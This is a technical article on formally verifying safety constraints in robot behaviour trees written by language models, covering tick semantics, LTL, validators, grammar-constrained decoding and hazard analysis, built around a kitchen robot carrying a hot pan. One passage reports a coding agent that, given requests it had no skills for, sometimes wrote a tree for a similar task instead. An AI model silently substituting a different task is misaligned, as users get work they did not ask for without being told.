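# Building formally verifiable safety constraints into behaviour trees generated by language models

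## Behaviour trees, safety constraints and formal verification

A behaviour tree is a tree-shaped program that selects, many times a second, which of a robot's ready-made skills, such as driving or grasping, should run. The tree sets the order in which skills run and the conditions under which they start and stop, but it contains no motor control. Computer-game programmers developed behaviour trees for game characters, and roboticists later adopted them. Large language models, the technology behind chat assistants, can now write these trees from instructions in plain English.

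A behaviour tree can follow every rule of the notation and still drive a robot into someone. For more assurance than trial runs can give, engineers write a safety constraint, which is a logical formula for what must never happen, and try to prove that no execution of the tree violates it. For example, a kitchen robot carrying a hot pan from the hob to the table must not drive while a person is within 0.5 m. The hazard, a state or event that can lead to harm, is a moving robot with a hot pan next to a person.

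### How a tree runs

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the classical formulation. The root sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed frequency, and a node executes only if it receives one. The node then returns one of three statuses to its parent: success if it has achieved its goal, running if it is still under way, and failure otherwise. "Tick" also refers to the whole evaluation, from when the root sends the signal until it has a status of its own.

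The leaves of a behaviour tree are action nodes and condition nodes. An action node runs a skill and may return "running" until the skill finishes. A condition node tests a fact, such as whether the gripper holds the pan, and immediately returns success or failure.

The inner nodes route the ticks. A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, then returns that status without ticking the rest. It succeeds only if every child succeeds. A fallback, called a selector in some libraries, also ticks its children from left to right but stops at the first that returns success or running, and fails only if every child fails. Sequences express "do this, then that", and fallbacks express "try this, and if it fails try that". The other two kinds, parallel nodes and decorators, are less common. A parallel node ticks all N of its children and succeeds once M of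 them have succeeded, where the designer chooses M. A decorator has a single child and alters its status or limits its ticks, for example by swapping success and failure.

Nodes often need to share information, such as the position of the table. They do so through the blackboard, a set of variables that any node in the tree can read and write.

### The kitchen tree, tick by tick

The simplest tree for the kitchen task has one sequence and three actions:

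Sequence(PickPan, DriveToTable, PlacePan)

Suppose the tree ticks ten times a second and the grasp finishes at tick 40, when a person is standing 0.55 m away. At that tick PickPan returns success, so the sequence goes on to DriveToTable, which starts the wheels and returns running. The sequence then also returns running, and PlacePan receives no tick.

In the next tenth of a second, the person leans in and the distance falls to 0.45 m. At tick 41 the sequence goes straight back to DriveToTable, which returns running again, and the robot keeps moving with the hot pan although the person is now within the forbidden distance. No node has malfunctioned, but none reads the distance, so it has no effect on the tree. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that in a classical tree, the designer must usually have encoded any adaptation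 beforehand, as a condition, a fallback branch or a recovery subtree.

### Why trees and not state machines

The older way to coordinate skills is a finite state machine, in which each skill is a state and explicit transitions connect the states. Colledanchise and Ögren compare these transitions to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which jumps elsewhere in the program and never returns. A robot that must react to events at any moment needs many transitions, up to n(n − 1) among n states, and a designer who removes a state must revise every transition that led to it. In a behaviour tree, control always returns to the parent, as it does after a function call. According to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), a module "only has to know if it succeeded or not". The same article reports that game programmers encountered the problems with state machines first, because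 grasping and navigation are trivial in a virtual world and they could build large sets of skills long before roboticists could.

*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the difference between the two designs, using the same low-level skills in both. The plain state machine for a pick-and-place task had 5 nodes and 4 edges and could not recover from disturbances. Making it reactive took 15 edits and left it with 6 nodes and 18 edges, while the tree was reactive from the start. Small changes took a similar number of edits in both designs. Adding a behaviour that recharges a low battery took 8 edits in either, and adding one that tucks in the arm took 6 in the tree and 5 in the state machine. The gap widens as the task grows, because adding a state that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere, such as stopping when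 a person is present, takes 4 + n edits in a machine of n states.

The robot performed the task in the same way under both designs, so the case for trees is that they are easier to maintain. Iovino and colleagues also report that industry still prefers state machines, and they concede that a state machine is easier for an operator to follow in one respect, because its diagram shows the possible next actions, whereas a tree can jump to any branch at the next tick.

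### Reactive nodes and nodes with memory

Sequence(PersonClear, DriveToTable) puts a condition before the driving. PersonClear succeeds when nobody is within 0.5 m. At tick 40 the person is 0.55 m away, so PersonClear succeeds and DriveToTable returns running. At tick 41 the person is 0.45 m away, and the result depends on the type of sequence.

A reactive sequence starts again from its first child at every tick. If PersonClear fails while DriveToTable is running, the sequence returns failure without ticking DriveToTable, which the library then halts. A sequence with memory resumes at the child that was running, so it ticks DriveToTable without rechecking PersonClear, and the robot drives on. The two trees have the same children in the same order and may look identical on a diagram.

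Memory is still useful in some places. If the sequence over the three kitchen skills were reactive, tick 41 would begin with PickPan, although the pan is already in the gripper. Unless PickPan returned success immediately, the robot would stop driving and try to grasp again. Colledanchise and Ögren describe nodes with memory as a convenience for children that don't need to be executed again, and show that extra conditions can produce the same effect in a tree without memory. Colledanchise and Faconti (2023) warn in their reference page for BehaviorTree.CPP's reactive sequence that the node "should not have more than a single asynchronous child", meaning a child that may keep running from one tick to the next. The kitchen tree has three such children, so it needs memory across the three skills. It also needs constant re-checking around the skill that moves the wheels.

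Differences between behaviour tree libraries make formal verification harder. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) describes BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, and PyTrees, a Python one, both of which connect to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. The two libraries name nodes differently, and BehaviorTree.CPP has reversed how its SequenceNode handles a running child. In ROS's *BT::SequenceNode Class Reference*, dated February 2019, the sequence ticks the earlier children again when a child is running. Faconti (2025), in *sequence_node.h File Reference*, documents the opposite for version 4. The version 4 source code, ROS's *sequence_node.cpp*, confirms the change. The node keeps a counter that stays at a running child and returns to the start only when a child fails or the whole sequence has finished.

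| Node | Where the next tick resumes after a child returned running |
|---|---|
| BehaviorTree.CPP `SequenceNode`, 2019 documentation | at the first child |
| BehaviorTree.CPP `Sequence`, version 4 | at the running child |
| BehaviorTree.CPP `ReactiveSequence` | at the first child |
| PyTrees `Sequence`, memory on | at the running child |
| PyTrees `Sequence`, memory off | at the first child |

PyTrees' guide *Composites* recommends a sequence without memory for guards "that you always want checked off". The current signature requires the programmer to choose whether a sequence has memory, but an earlier release turned memory on by default. A language model trained on code from several periods may therefore write a plain `Sequence` where the tree's safety depends on one without memory.

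The danger is not hypothetical. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, rebuilt a published tree for a drone that must land when its battery becomes critical. The tree relied on nodes with memory. Their tool found an execution in which the drone was already reacting to a low battery when the level became critical; the tree resumed the running branch, skipped the battery checks and never started the landing. (The same paper equates a PyTrees sequence with a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP. By PyTrees' own documentation, that is true only with memory off.)

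### Trees as transition systems

To prove properties of a program that runs indefinitely in a changing world, we usually model it as a transition system. This consists of a set S of states, a subset of S containing the initial states, a set E of choices open to the environment, and a relation T. A triple (s, e, s′) belongs to T if the system can move from state s to state s′ when the environment chooses e. A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and follows T at each step. A state is reachable if it appears in some run.

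For the kitchen, let one step be one tick. A state must record where the pan is (hob, gripper or table), where the robot is (hob, on the way or table), whether a person is near (within 0.5 m), whether the base is moving, and which of its three children the sequence will resume at, because that memory affects what happens next. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 combinations, many of them unreachable, such as a pan on the table while the robot is still trying to pick it up. At each step the environment determines whether a person is near and whether the current skill finishes, fails or continues, and then the tree ticks. The state describes the situation at the end of the tick, before the person can move again.

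Environment choices need no probabilities, because the model includes every possibility, however unlikely, and a proof must cover them all. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) uses a transition function that maps a given node, set of statuses, blackboard and input to a set of possible successors. The paper contrasts this with earlier work from control theory, which put the environment entirely under the tree's control and so could not represent wind acting on a drone. That approach could not represent a person in a kitchen either, since people act at least as independently as the wind.

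The same formalisation establishes when an exhaustive search is possible. If the blackboard and the inputs can take only finitely many values, the tree is equivalent to a finite state machine, and a program can in principle visit every state. If the blackboard can hold unbounded whole numbers, the tree has the power of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, and no algorithm can answer every question about every such tree. Verifiers therefore tend to work with bounded ranges, such as a distance grouped into a few bands.

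### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

A safety property states that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so by some definite tick, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. The kitchen constraint is a safety property, and tick 41 above is enough to show that it was violated. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the pan reaching the table. No finite part of a run can show that a liveness property is violated, because the good event might still happen. A counterexample has to be an infinite run in which it never does, typically a loop.

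Engineers need both. A robot that never leaves the hob satisfies the safety constraint perfectly and delivers nothing.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about runs. It combines simple facts about single states using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "implies" (→) and operators that refer to time. In the table, *near* means a person is within 0.5 m, *moving* means the base is in motion, *held* means the gripper holds the pan, and *placed* means the pan is on the table.

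| Operator | True at tick i if | Kitchen example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, G φ | φ is true at i and at every later tick | G ¬(near ∧ moving) | The robot never moves while a person is near |
| eventually, F φ | φ is true at i or at some later tick | F placed | The pan reaches the table at some point |
| next, X φ | φ is true at tick i + 1 | G (near → X ¬moving) | If a person is near at one tick, the base is still at the next |
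| until, φ U ψ | ψ is true at some tick j ≥ i, and φ at every tick from i up to j − 1 | ¬moving U held | The base stays still until the gripper holds the pan |

The formula "always p", where p concerns one state at a time, requires p to hold in every reachable state. Such a condition is called an invariant, and the first row is an example.

Neither the "always" example nor the "next" example implies the other. The "next" formula is looser because it allows the robot one tick in which to stop, but it is also stricter because it forbids motion at the following tick even if the person has already stepped away. The meaning of "next" also depends on the model. In BehaVerify it means the next tick, not the next node to become active within the same tick. The "until" formula, ¬moving U held, requires the gripper to hold the pan at some point, so a robot whose grasp fails forever violates it even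 if the robot never moves. An engineer who only wants to forbid driving off without the pan should use (¬moving U held) ∨ G ¬moving, which is also satisfied if the base never moves.

Liveness usually depends on how the environment behaves. If a person stands beside the robot for ever, a robot that respects the safety constraint will wait for ever, and F placed is false. A provable version has to be conditional, stating that if people eventually stay clear and the skills eventually succeed, then the pan eventually reaches the table.

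A system can satisfy a safety property but violate a liveness property, as an example in the BehaVerify paper shows. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two neural networks to choose the moves of a simulated drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The first was 100% accurate on its training data and the second 99.95%. Both satisfied the safety property that the drone never enters an obstacle, but only the first satisfied the liveness property that the drone always eventually reaches an obstacle-free goal. For the second, the verifier returned a run in which the drone stopped moving and never reached the goal.

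### What a proof about a tree consists of

A formal proof about a behaviour tree requires four things: the tree, with exact semantics for every node, including which ones have memory; a model of the environment and the skills that specifies what may change between ticks; a formula stating the property to be proved; and an argument that covers every run of the tree in that environment. The argument is either a mathematical derivation or a complete search by a model checker, a program that either confirms the formula or returns a run that violates it, called a counterexample.

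The reactive sequence ReactiveSequence(PersonClear, DriveToTable) satisfies G ¬(near ∧ moving). The proof assumes that only DriveToTable moves the base, and that the base is still during any tick that does not reach DriveToTable. A reactive sequence ticks DriveToTable only if PersonClear has succeeded earlier in the same tick. PersonClear succeeds only if no person is near, and in the model people do not move during a tick. So whenever the base is moving, no person is near. This holds at every tick of every run, as the formula requires. The proof fails for a sequence with memory, which can tick DriveToTable without PersonClear having succeeded in the same tick, as in the counterexample at ticks 40 and 41.

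The first assumption needs closer scrutiny because it concerns the skill rather than the tree. When a PyTrees selector switches to a higher-priority branch, it sends a stop signal down the branch that was running. Each behaviour's developer must write the code that catches this signal and shuts the behaviour down properly. If the driving skill ignores the signal, the wheels keep turning even though the proof is still logically valid.

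Testing involves running the robot or a simulation many times and looking for violations, so the result covers only those runs. If a person comes too close during one delivery in a thousand, 500 independent test deliveries have about a 61% chance of missing the case, whereas an exhaustive search finds it however rare it is. However, tests on the physical robot exercise the actual sensors, brakes and driving skill, which a proof only describes. A proof also covers only the requirements that someone wrote into a formula. The drone tree that skipped its battery checks had already undergone formal verification, but the flaw went unreported because the earlier specification did not require the battery check.

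### Building a constraint in, or checking for it afterwards

Engineers can build a safety constraint into a behaviour tree during generation or check the finished tree against it. This division follows the one Rostamnia and colleagues draw between generation, which produces a tree from a higher-level description such as a natural-language instruction, and refinement, which corrects an existing tree.

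A constraint built in during generation limits which trees can be produced. The language model that writes the tree might have access only to a version of DriveToTable that includes its reactive check. Or an algorithm might assemble the tree from the formula by a method whose every output provably satisfies it, which makes the tree correct by construction. If the check comes after generation instead, the language model can write any tree, and a verifier then tests it. If the verifier returns a counterexample, someone has to repair or discard the tree, or the counterexample has to go back to the language model for another attempt.

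Building the constraint into tree generation prevents whole classes of mistake, but only those that somebody foresaw, and only if the construction is sound. For example, if a rule places PersonClear before every driving action under a sequence with memory, every tree will contain the check, but none will repeat it while the robot is driving. A model checker would catch that error on the first tree, but it can't supply a better tree, and its result is only as reliable as its model of the kitchen. The two approaches are compatible, and a tree is often simpler to verify when its generator inserted the check, because the proof can follow the structure that the check imposes.

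## How language models generate behaviour trees and what restricts their output

Suppose the user of the kitchen robot types "Take the pan to the table, and don't drive while anyone is close." The generator, the language model that writes the tree, receives this sentence inside a longer prompt. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a typical prompt layout from a system that turns spoken or typed commands into trees for swarms of simple robots. The prompt contains an instruction to write only a behaviour tree, the complete list of permitted actions and conditions, the skeleton of the required file, and the user's command.

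The model replies with a file in XML or JSON, two common text formats for nested data. For the BehaviorTree.CPP library, a good reply to the kitchen request would be:

```xml
<root BTCPP_format="4">
  <BehaviorTree ID="ServePan">
    <Sequence>
      <PickPan/>
      <ReactiveSequence>
        <PersonClear min_distance="0.5"/>
        <DriveToTable max_speed="0.3"/>
      </ReactiveSequence>
      <PlacePan/>
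    </Sequence>
  </BehaviorTree>
</root>
```

The outer sequence has memory and the inner one is reactive, as the kitchen task requires.

A parser then reads the file and rebuilds the nested structure, or stops with an error if, say, a tag is never closed. A validator compares the result with what the robot supports. If both steps succeed, the runtime creates a node for each element, connects each leaf to the code of its skill and starts ticking. The format depends on the library. PyTrees had no standard file format for whole trees, so *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) defines its own in JSON.

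The model usually finishes writing the tree before the robot moves. The 12-billion-parameter model trained in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) took about a minute to write a tree, which the robot then ran at high frequency without calling the model again. When the person leans in at tick 41, only a condition already in the tree can stop the robot.

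### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose model, but the result depends heavily on whether the prompt includes an example. Adami and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 20 requests for tabletop tasks, each with a photograph and a list of skills. Without an example tree, neither model produced anything the robot could run. Their output was prose or trees drawn as text, and when told to use JSON, they added fields the robot's software did not support, such as a name on a sequence. With one example in the prompt, GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the requests and Gemini 3 Flash on all of them.

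Listing the available skills in a prompt does not guarantee that a language model will use only those skills. In *From Prompts to Pavement*, Goba, Gado and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write new subtrees for a simulated car whenever its standard tree failed. They relied on instructions and examples to restrict the model to the available leaf nodes, and a human expert repaired malformed subtrees before the car executed them.

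Fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of instructions and trees, so that it learns the format and the skill names. LLM-BRAIn (Lykov and Tsetserukou, 2023) was an early system of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data generated by language models, and tested it by asking people which of two trees came from the machine. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2024) pointed out in *BTGenBot* that this test does not measure whether a tree is correct. They trained on about 600 trees from open-source robotics projects instead. With no example in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of syntactically correct trees over seven tasks from 0% to 71% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 28% to 86% for another. In a later round with nine tasks, however, no tree written without an example achieved its task, mostly because the parameters did not match the expected format.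 The successor, BTGenBot-2 (2026), used smaller models and, according to Majeed and Majid, added recovery based on a validator.

Majeed and Majid fine-tuned Falcon3-Instruct-10B on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and behaviour trees. They then gave it 50 new commands and counted how many of its answers their parser accepted.

| Examples in the prompt | Accepted before fine-tuning | Accepted after fine-tuning |
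|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 72% |
| one | 86% | 92% |
| two | 94% | 98% |

A single example improved the untrained model's output more than fine-tuning without an example did. The parser still rejected 28% of the trees that the fine-tuned model wrote without examples. These percentages measure only whether a tree loads. Majeed and Majid did not measure whether the swarm completed its task, and they leave formal safety verification to future work. CommandSwarm puts a safety classifier, a model that rejects dangerous commands, in front of the generator, but Majeed and Majid did not test it separately. Such a filter would help little in the kitchen, because "take the pan to the table" is a harmless command and the danger comes from the tree that carries it out.

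Fine-tuning can also make a model sensitive to what else is in the prompt. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) trained small models first on the rules of an invented physical world and then on writing trees for a robot arm that must move objects in a safe order. When they added up to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of those rules to the prompt, the share of valid trees from a LLaMA model fell from 100% to 0%, because it wrote analysis instead of XML. They restored the share to 100% by having the model decide the order in one call, from a summary of at most 800 tokens, and write the tree from that order in a second call. An engineer who pastes a long safety manual into the prompt of a small fine-tuned model may have the same problem.

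### Generating trees through code and coding agents

A model can also write a tree indirectly, as program code. In Code-BT (2025), which Salfity and colleagues describe, the model writes Python under fixed rules, and a program analyses the structure of that Python and converts it to XML. The designer still has to maintain the skill library in the prompt, and the method uses several rounds of feedback. (Hybrid systems pair the language model with a symbolic planner, which needs a formal model of the domain.)

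A coding agent is a language model that can call tools and work through several steps before it submits a program. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) gave such an agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the programming interface of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The agent wrote the skills in Python and a script that combined them into a behaviour tree. Its programs worked, but without design guidelines it put much of the decision-making into the Python code, which contained 24 behavioural conditions across two behaviours. With eight guidelines from an expert, the number fell to 11.

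A verification program that reads only the tree cannot check a condition inside a skill. If the agent put the check for people in the Python code of DriveToTable, the robot might behave safely, but nobody could establish that from the tree. One of the eight guidelines therefore requires safety constraints to be visible in the script.

Salfity and colleagues give their agent less freedom. It must build the tree from skills the robot already has, and cannot write new ones or change them. The agent first queries a server on the robot through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and external tools. The server returns a description of the skills, which a developer wrote before deployment, so the person giving the instruction does not need to know what the robot can do or how its software is built.

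### Restrictions on the output

**A whitelist of skills** names every leaf that the tree may contain. CommandSwarm's parser rejects any tree with another leaf, so an invented skill such as `WaitForPersonToLeave` never reaches the robot. Repairing a tree is riskier than rejecting it. Izzo and colleagues used a program to delete unrecognised actions and surplus parameters, which raised one model's score from four to seven of nine tasks. But if the model had invented a name for a safety check, the program would have deleted the check and left a tree that was still valid.

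**Typed parameters** limit the values a skill can receive. If `min_distance` must be a number, the validator rejects `min_distance="near"`. Unless the developer also sets a permitted range, it accepts `min_distance="0.05"`, which would let the robot drive with a person 6 cm away. The validator can also require the names of places and objects to come from a list defined for the robot.

**Permitted operators** are the control-flow nodes that the tree may use. In the simulated robot's contract, Salfity and colleagues give the sequence node a `memory` field. The contract allows it to be either true or false, although the choice determines whether the kitchen robot keeps checking for people as it drives.

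Rules about operators can also exclude safe trees. Adami and colleagues train their model never to put a node directly under another of the same type, which prevents runaway nesting. Their format has only one type of sequence and no field for memory, so the kitchen tree above, which places one sequence inside another, would break the rule. A designer using that format would have to express the check another way.

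**Templates** are ready-made pieces of tree with gaps for the model to fill. One from Salfity and colleagues searches several places for an object. A fallback tries the first place, picks up the object if it is there, and otherwise moves on to the next. A template makes the right structure easier to produce, but their validator does not require the agent to use one.

**Grammar-constrained decoding** applies the restriction while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, by assigning a probability p(t) to every possible next token t and choosing from that distribution. A grammar determines the set A of tokens that can legally come next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

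p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) for t in A, where the sum runs over all tokens u in A.

The output then always follows the grammar, provided the model finishes writing, but the rescaling can still change what the tree does. Suppose the model has just opened the reactive sequence and gives a probability of 0.90 to `PersonFarAway`, a condition that does not exist, 0.07 to `DriveToTable` and 0.03 to `PersonClear`. (For simplicity, each name is one token here.) The grammar excludes the invented condition, and the other two probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. The model gave a 93% probability to checking for people, but the decoder now has a 70% chance of choosing the driving action.

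Sathi and Tiwari found this kind of damage in practice. When they enforced the full BehaviorTree.CPP grammar at every step, their small fine-tuned models wrote trees that compiled but did the wrong thing. Forcing only the opening XML tag worked better. It stopped the models from starting with prose and left them free to write the rest. The formula suggests less damage for a model that already gives most of its probability to legal tokens, so the finding may not hold for larger models. Other methods constrain decoding with temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events as well as about syntax.

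### How well a contract works

Salfity and colleagues combine most of these restrictions in what they call a contract, which contains the skill library with typed parameters, the permitted operators, and optional templates. The agent retrieves the contract, writes a tree and submits it. The robot's software checks that the tree parses, that its operators are permitted, that every leaf is a real skill and that the parameters have the right types. If a check fails, the agent receives the specific error and can try again, up to five times.

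They tested the method on 110 simulated household tasks, of which 60 covered five types of task and 50 varied the wording of the instructions. They used two models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma4:31b, a smaller open model that runs on a local computer. A task counted as a success only if the simulated world ended in the required state.

| Model | Templates | Valid at first attempt (60 tasks) | Success (60 tasks) | Success (50 reworded tasks) |
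|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma4:31b | no | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma4:31b | yes | 90% | 83% | 82% |

Templates helped Gemma most on tasks that needed a fallback. It failed all 12 tasks of the form "search the pantry, then the fridge, and put the bread on the table if you find it" without templates, but completed seven with them. Templates also raised its score from two to six out of ten on instructions that contained a restriction, such as "only if needed". These samples are small, but safety instructions often contain restrictions of this kind.

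The trees that passed validation and then failed are the most relevant to safety. In total, across both models, with and without templates, 87 of 440 simulated runs failed. The agent never produced a valid tree in only 14 of those. In the other 73, the tree passed every check and then stopped with an error, ran out of time or finished without achieving the goal. A typical error was an attempt to grasp an object while the gripper already held one.

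Salfity and colleagues also ran 14 tasks on a wheeled robot, a Husarion Panther, whose navigation software was closed to the agent. In one task, which resembled the kitchen constraint, the robot had to drive to a vending machine, stop if it detected a person, wait, and then continue. The agent always produced a valid tree, retrying if necessary. The researchers judged success by watching the robot and tried to trigger every branch of each tree. Without templates, Sonnet completed all 14 tasks and Gemma scored 13.5. Both scored slightly lower with templates, which the researchers attribute to the templates being less suited to this robot's skills.

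Finally, they made ten requests that the robot had no skills for and counted how often the agent refused to write a tree. Sonnet refused seven in simulation and seven on the physical robot, while Gemma refused five in simulation and seven on the robot. In most of the remaining cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, when asked to call the lift, it had the robot drive somewhere and wait. Similarly, if a user asked a kitchen robot without a speech skill to warn people before driving, the agent might write a valid tree that leaves out the warning.

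### Which restriction catches which error

The errors in these experiments fall into four classes.

| Error | Kitchen example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tree | a tag is never closed, or a node has an unsupported field | the parser and the format check; grammar-constrained decoding prevents it |
| Invented skill | `WaitForPersonToLeave` | the whitelist |
| Wrong control flow | a fallback where the tree needs a sequence | the operator list, if the operator is forbidden; templates make the error rarer |
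| Missing safety condition | Sequence(PickPan, DriveToTable, PlacePan) | none of these restrictions |

A behaviour tree can be malformed even when its JSON is valid. One of the models that Adami and colleagues trained wrote parseable JSON every time, but 60% of its trees had missing or unsupported fields, and only 40% of its attempts succeeded. A validator therefore has to check each node's fields as well as the JSON syntax. The failure categories in CommandSwarm (answers that are not XML, malformed XML, incomplete trees and unsupported node names) all belong to the first two rows of the table, so a generator could avoid all of them and still omit every safety condition.

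Wrong control flow can reverse the meaning of a safety condition even when every name, parameter and operator in the tree is legal. If the generator writes Fallback(PersonClear, DriveToTable), the fallback succeeds without running DriveToTable whenever PersonClear succeeds, so the robot stays still when nobody is near. When a person comes within 0.5 m, PersonClear fails and the fallback runs DriveToTable, so the robot drives only when a person is too close.

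A tree with a missing safety condition can pass because the checks cover only whether each node is allowed and correctly filled in. If PersonClear is deleted from the kitchen tree, the remaining nodes still pass, and a reactive sequence with one child is still a valid sequence. The contract lists both PersonClear and PickPan as skills the robot has, but it doesn't state that driving with a hot pan requires PersonClear.

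Sathi and Tiwari measured this kind of omission. In some of their scenes, one object lies on top of another, and the tree must contain a guard that checks whether the lower object is accessible and clears it if not. One fine-tuned version of a Qwen model wrote trees that passed the format check in 89% of 82 scenes, but included the guard in only half of the scenes that needed it. The published percentages imply that 58 scenes needed the guard, so at least 20 trees passed the check without it. Many of the other fine-tuned versions, after training on examples that contained the guard, included it every time. However, Sathi and Tiwari note that the presence of a guard does not show that it protects the right object.

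They could count the missing guards because they had already written the rule that stacked objects need one. A kitchen validator could similarly reject any tree where DriveToTable runs outside a reactive sequence that begins with PersonClear. That rule would be easy to check, but someone must first recognise the hazard.

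## How planners identify hazards before the tree is written

In the kitchen request, the user pointed out the hazard by adding "don't drive while anyone is close", but many users will just say "take the pan to the table". Safety engineers have a procedure for finding hazards that users don't mention, and researchers have begun to build parts of it into robot planning software.

### Hazard analysis

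Planners identify hazards through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A team of experts lists the hazards of each machine function and their possible causes. The team then rates the risk and chooses a mitigation, which is a measure that removes the hazard or makes harm less likely. For the kitchen robot, the function is carrying a pan and the hazard is moving while someone is close. This could happen because a person walks up to the robot, the route passes an occupied chair, or the sensor misses someone. The mitigation is to stop while a person is within 0.5 m.

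Listing the causes of a hazard shows which ones a mitigation doesn't cover. Stopping for people addresses the first two causes but not the third, because PersonClear still succeeds if the sensor has missed the person.

SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* names four ratings: severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability. A burn from hot oil is severe, and exposure is high because people spend a lot of time in kitchens. Avoidability depends on the person, since an adult can usually step away from a robot that moves at 0.3 m/s but a toddler may not. Engineers use these ratings to derive a safety integrity level, which grades how reliably the protective function has to work.

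A thorough hazard analysis usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, so engineers have tried to speed it up with language models. Simply asking a model to list hazards gives answers that vary in structure and are hard to trace back to the description of the machine. SafeTRANS presents a tool that divides the work into stages. The model first expands a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, which an engineer reviews. After that review, the model proposes hazards using a prompt that includes relevant safety documents, and the engineer reviews the hazards too. The first review helps the engineer catch errors about what the robot can do before the model bases any hazards on them.

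In a small trial on a manufacturing task shared by people and robots, this workflow identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than workshops. Experts working without it still produced a more complete list.

### Deriving requirements from combinations of risk factors

HARA starts from a fixed list of functions, but a robot that accepts any instruction in plain English has no such list. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the instruction instead. It also needs a rule base written by experts, a specification of the robot and the text of safety standards, and it outputs safety requirements in English.

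Given the instruction "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", a parser picks out the risk factors, such as the child and the delivery. The system looks up each factor's physical attributes in the rule base. The entry for a child gives a height of 80 to 120 cm and a sideways acceleration of more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. A language model then combines up to three factors into an accident. For pairs, the prompt requires that removing either factor make the accident impossible. Finally, the system retrieves relevant passages from standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and the model writes requirements that the robot's hardware can meet.

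For the soup, the model described a scenario in which a child darts in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. A planner that accounted for the child but not the soup would have recommended that emergency stop. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

The kitchen constraint has the same problem if the pan is full of liquid. Suppose the robot can brake at up to a = 0.1 m/s² without spilling. At v = 0.3 m/s, its stopping distance is v²/2a = 0.09/0.2 = 0.45 m, and stopping takes three seconds. If it starts to brake when a person standing in its path is 0.5 m away, it violates the constraint for those three seconds and stops 5 cm from them. To stop 0.5 m away, it has to start braking at 0.95 m, or earlier if the person is walking towards it.

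Chen and colleagues expanded 48 instructions into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers then rated 108 scenarios from three methods on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 7.26 and a plain language model 6.43. A model prompted to reason step by step about the physics averaged 5.29, partly because its answers were repetitive. In one case about delivering hot water, it described variations of the same slip six times. But a language model used as a judge ranked the step-by-step answers above the plain ones, so automatic scoring can reward repetition.

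Adding the text of standards without the physical attributes didn't help either. The model judge scored the logical robustness of those requirements at 6.90, compared with 7.28 for requirements written with neither and 7.54 for the full system.

These ratings measure how good the scenarios are, but not how many hazards the system missed. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, not replace them.

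### Selecting rules from a stored set

If an organisation has safety rules, the planner has to work out which ones apply to the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, store 93 rules for tabletop work in an "explicit constraint space". Their selector takes an instruction, a photograph and the stored rules, and returns the rules it classifies as applicable. A planner then uses those rules, the instruction and the photograph to write a sequence of actions.

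The selector first has GPT-5.5 describe the photograph in words. An encoder turns the instruction and description together into a list of 1,024 numbers, and does the same for each rule. One small network maps rule i to a point xᵢ, and another maps the instruction and scene to a plane with direction w and offset b. The signed distance of the rule from the plane is

dᵢ = (w · xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖,

and the selector keeps the rule if dᵢ is positive. Because the plane depends on the scene, a rule about liquids near electronics can apply to one table and not to another, even if the instruction is the same.

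Wu and colleagues trained the selector on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 new ones with three tasks each. The selector found 37.5% of the rules that human annotators had marked as applicable, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were correct. It chose exactly the right set for 4 of the 150 tasks. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of meaning did worse, at 24.3% and 26.1%, with no exact matches. At the selector's rates, if eight rules applied to carrying a hot pan, it would find about three and add four or five that didn't apply.

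A second language model, the inspector, checks for the resulting errors. It compares the plan with the photograph and the selected rules, then either passes the plan or returns a corrected set of rules for another attempt. After three failures, the robot calls for human help. The best of three inspectors made the right decision on 97.7% of 390 test cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of the nine or so wrong decisions passed unsafe plans and how many rejected safe ones. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67.1% of the time.

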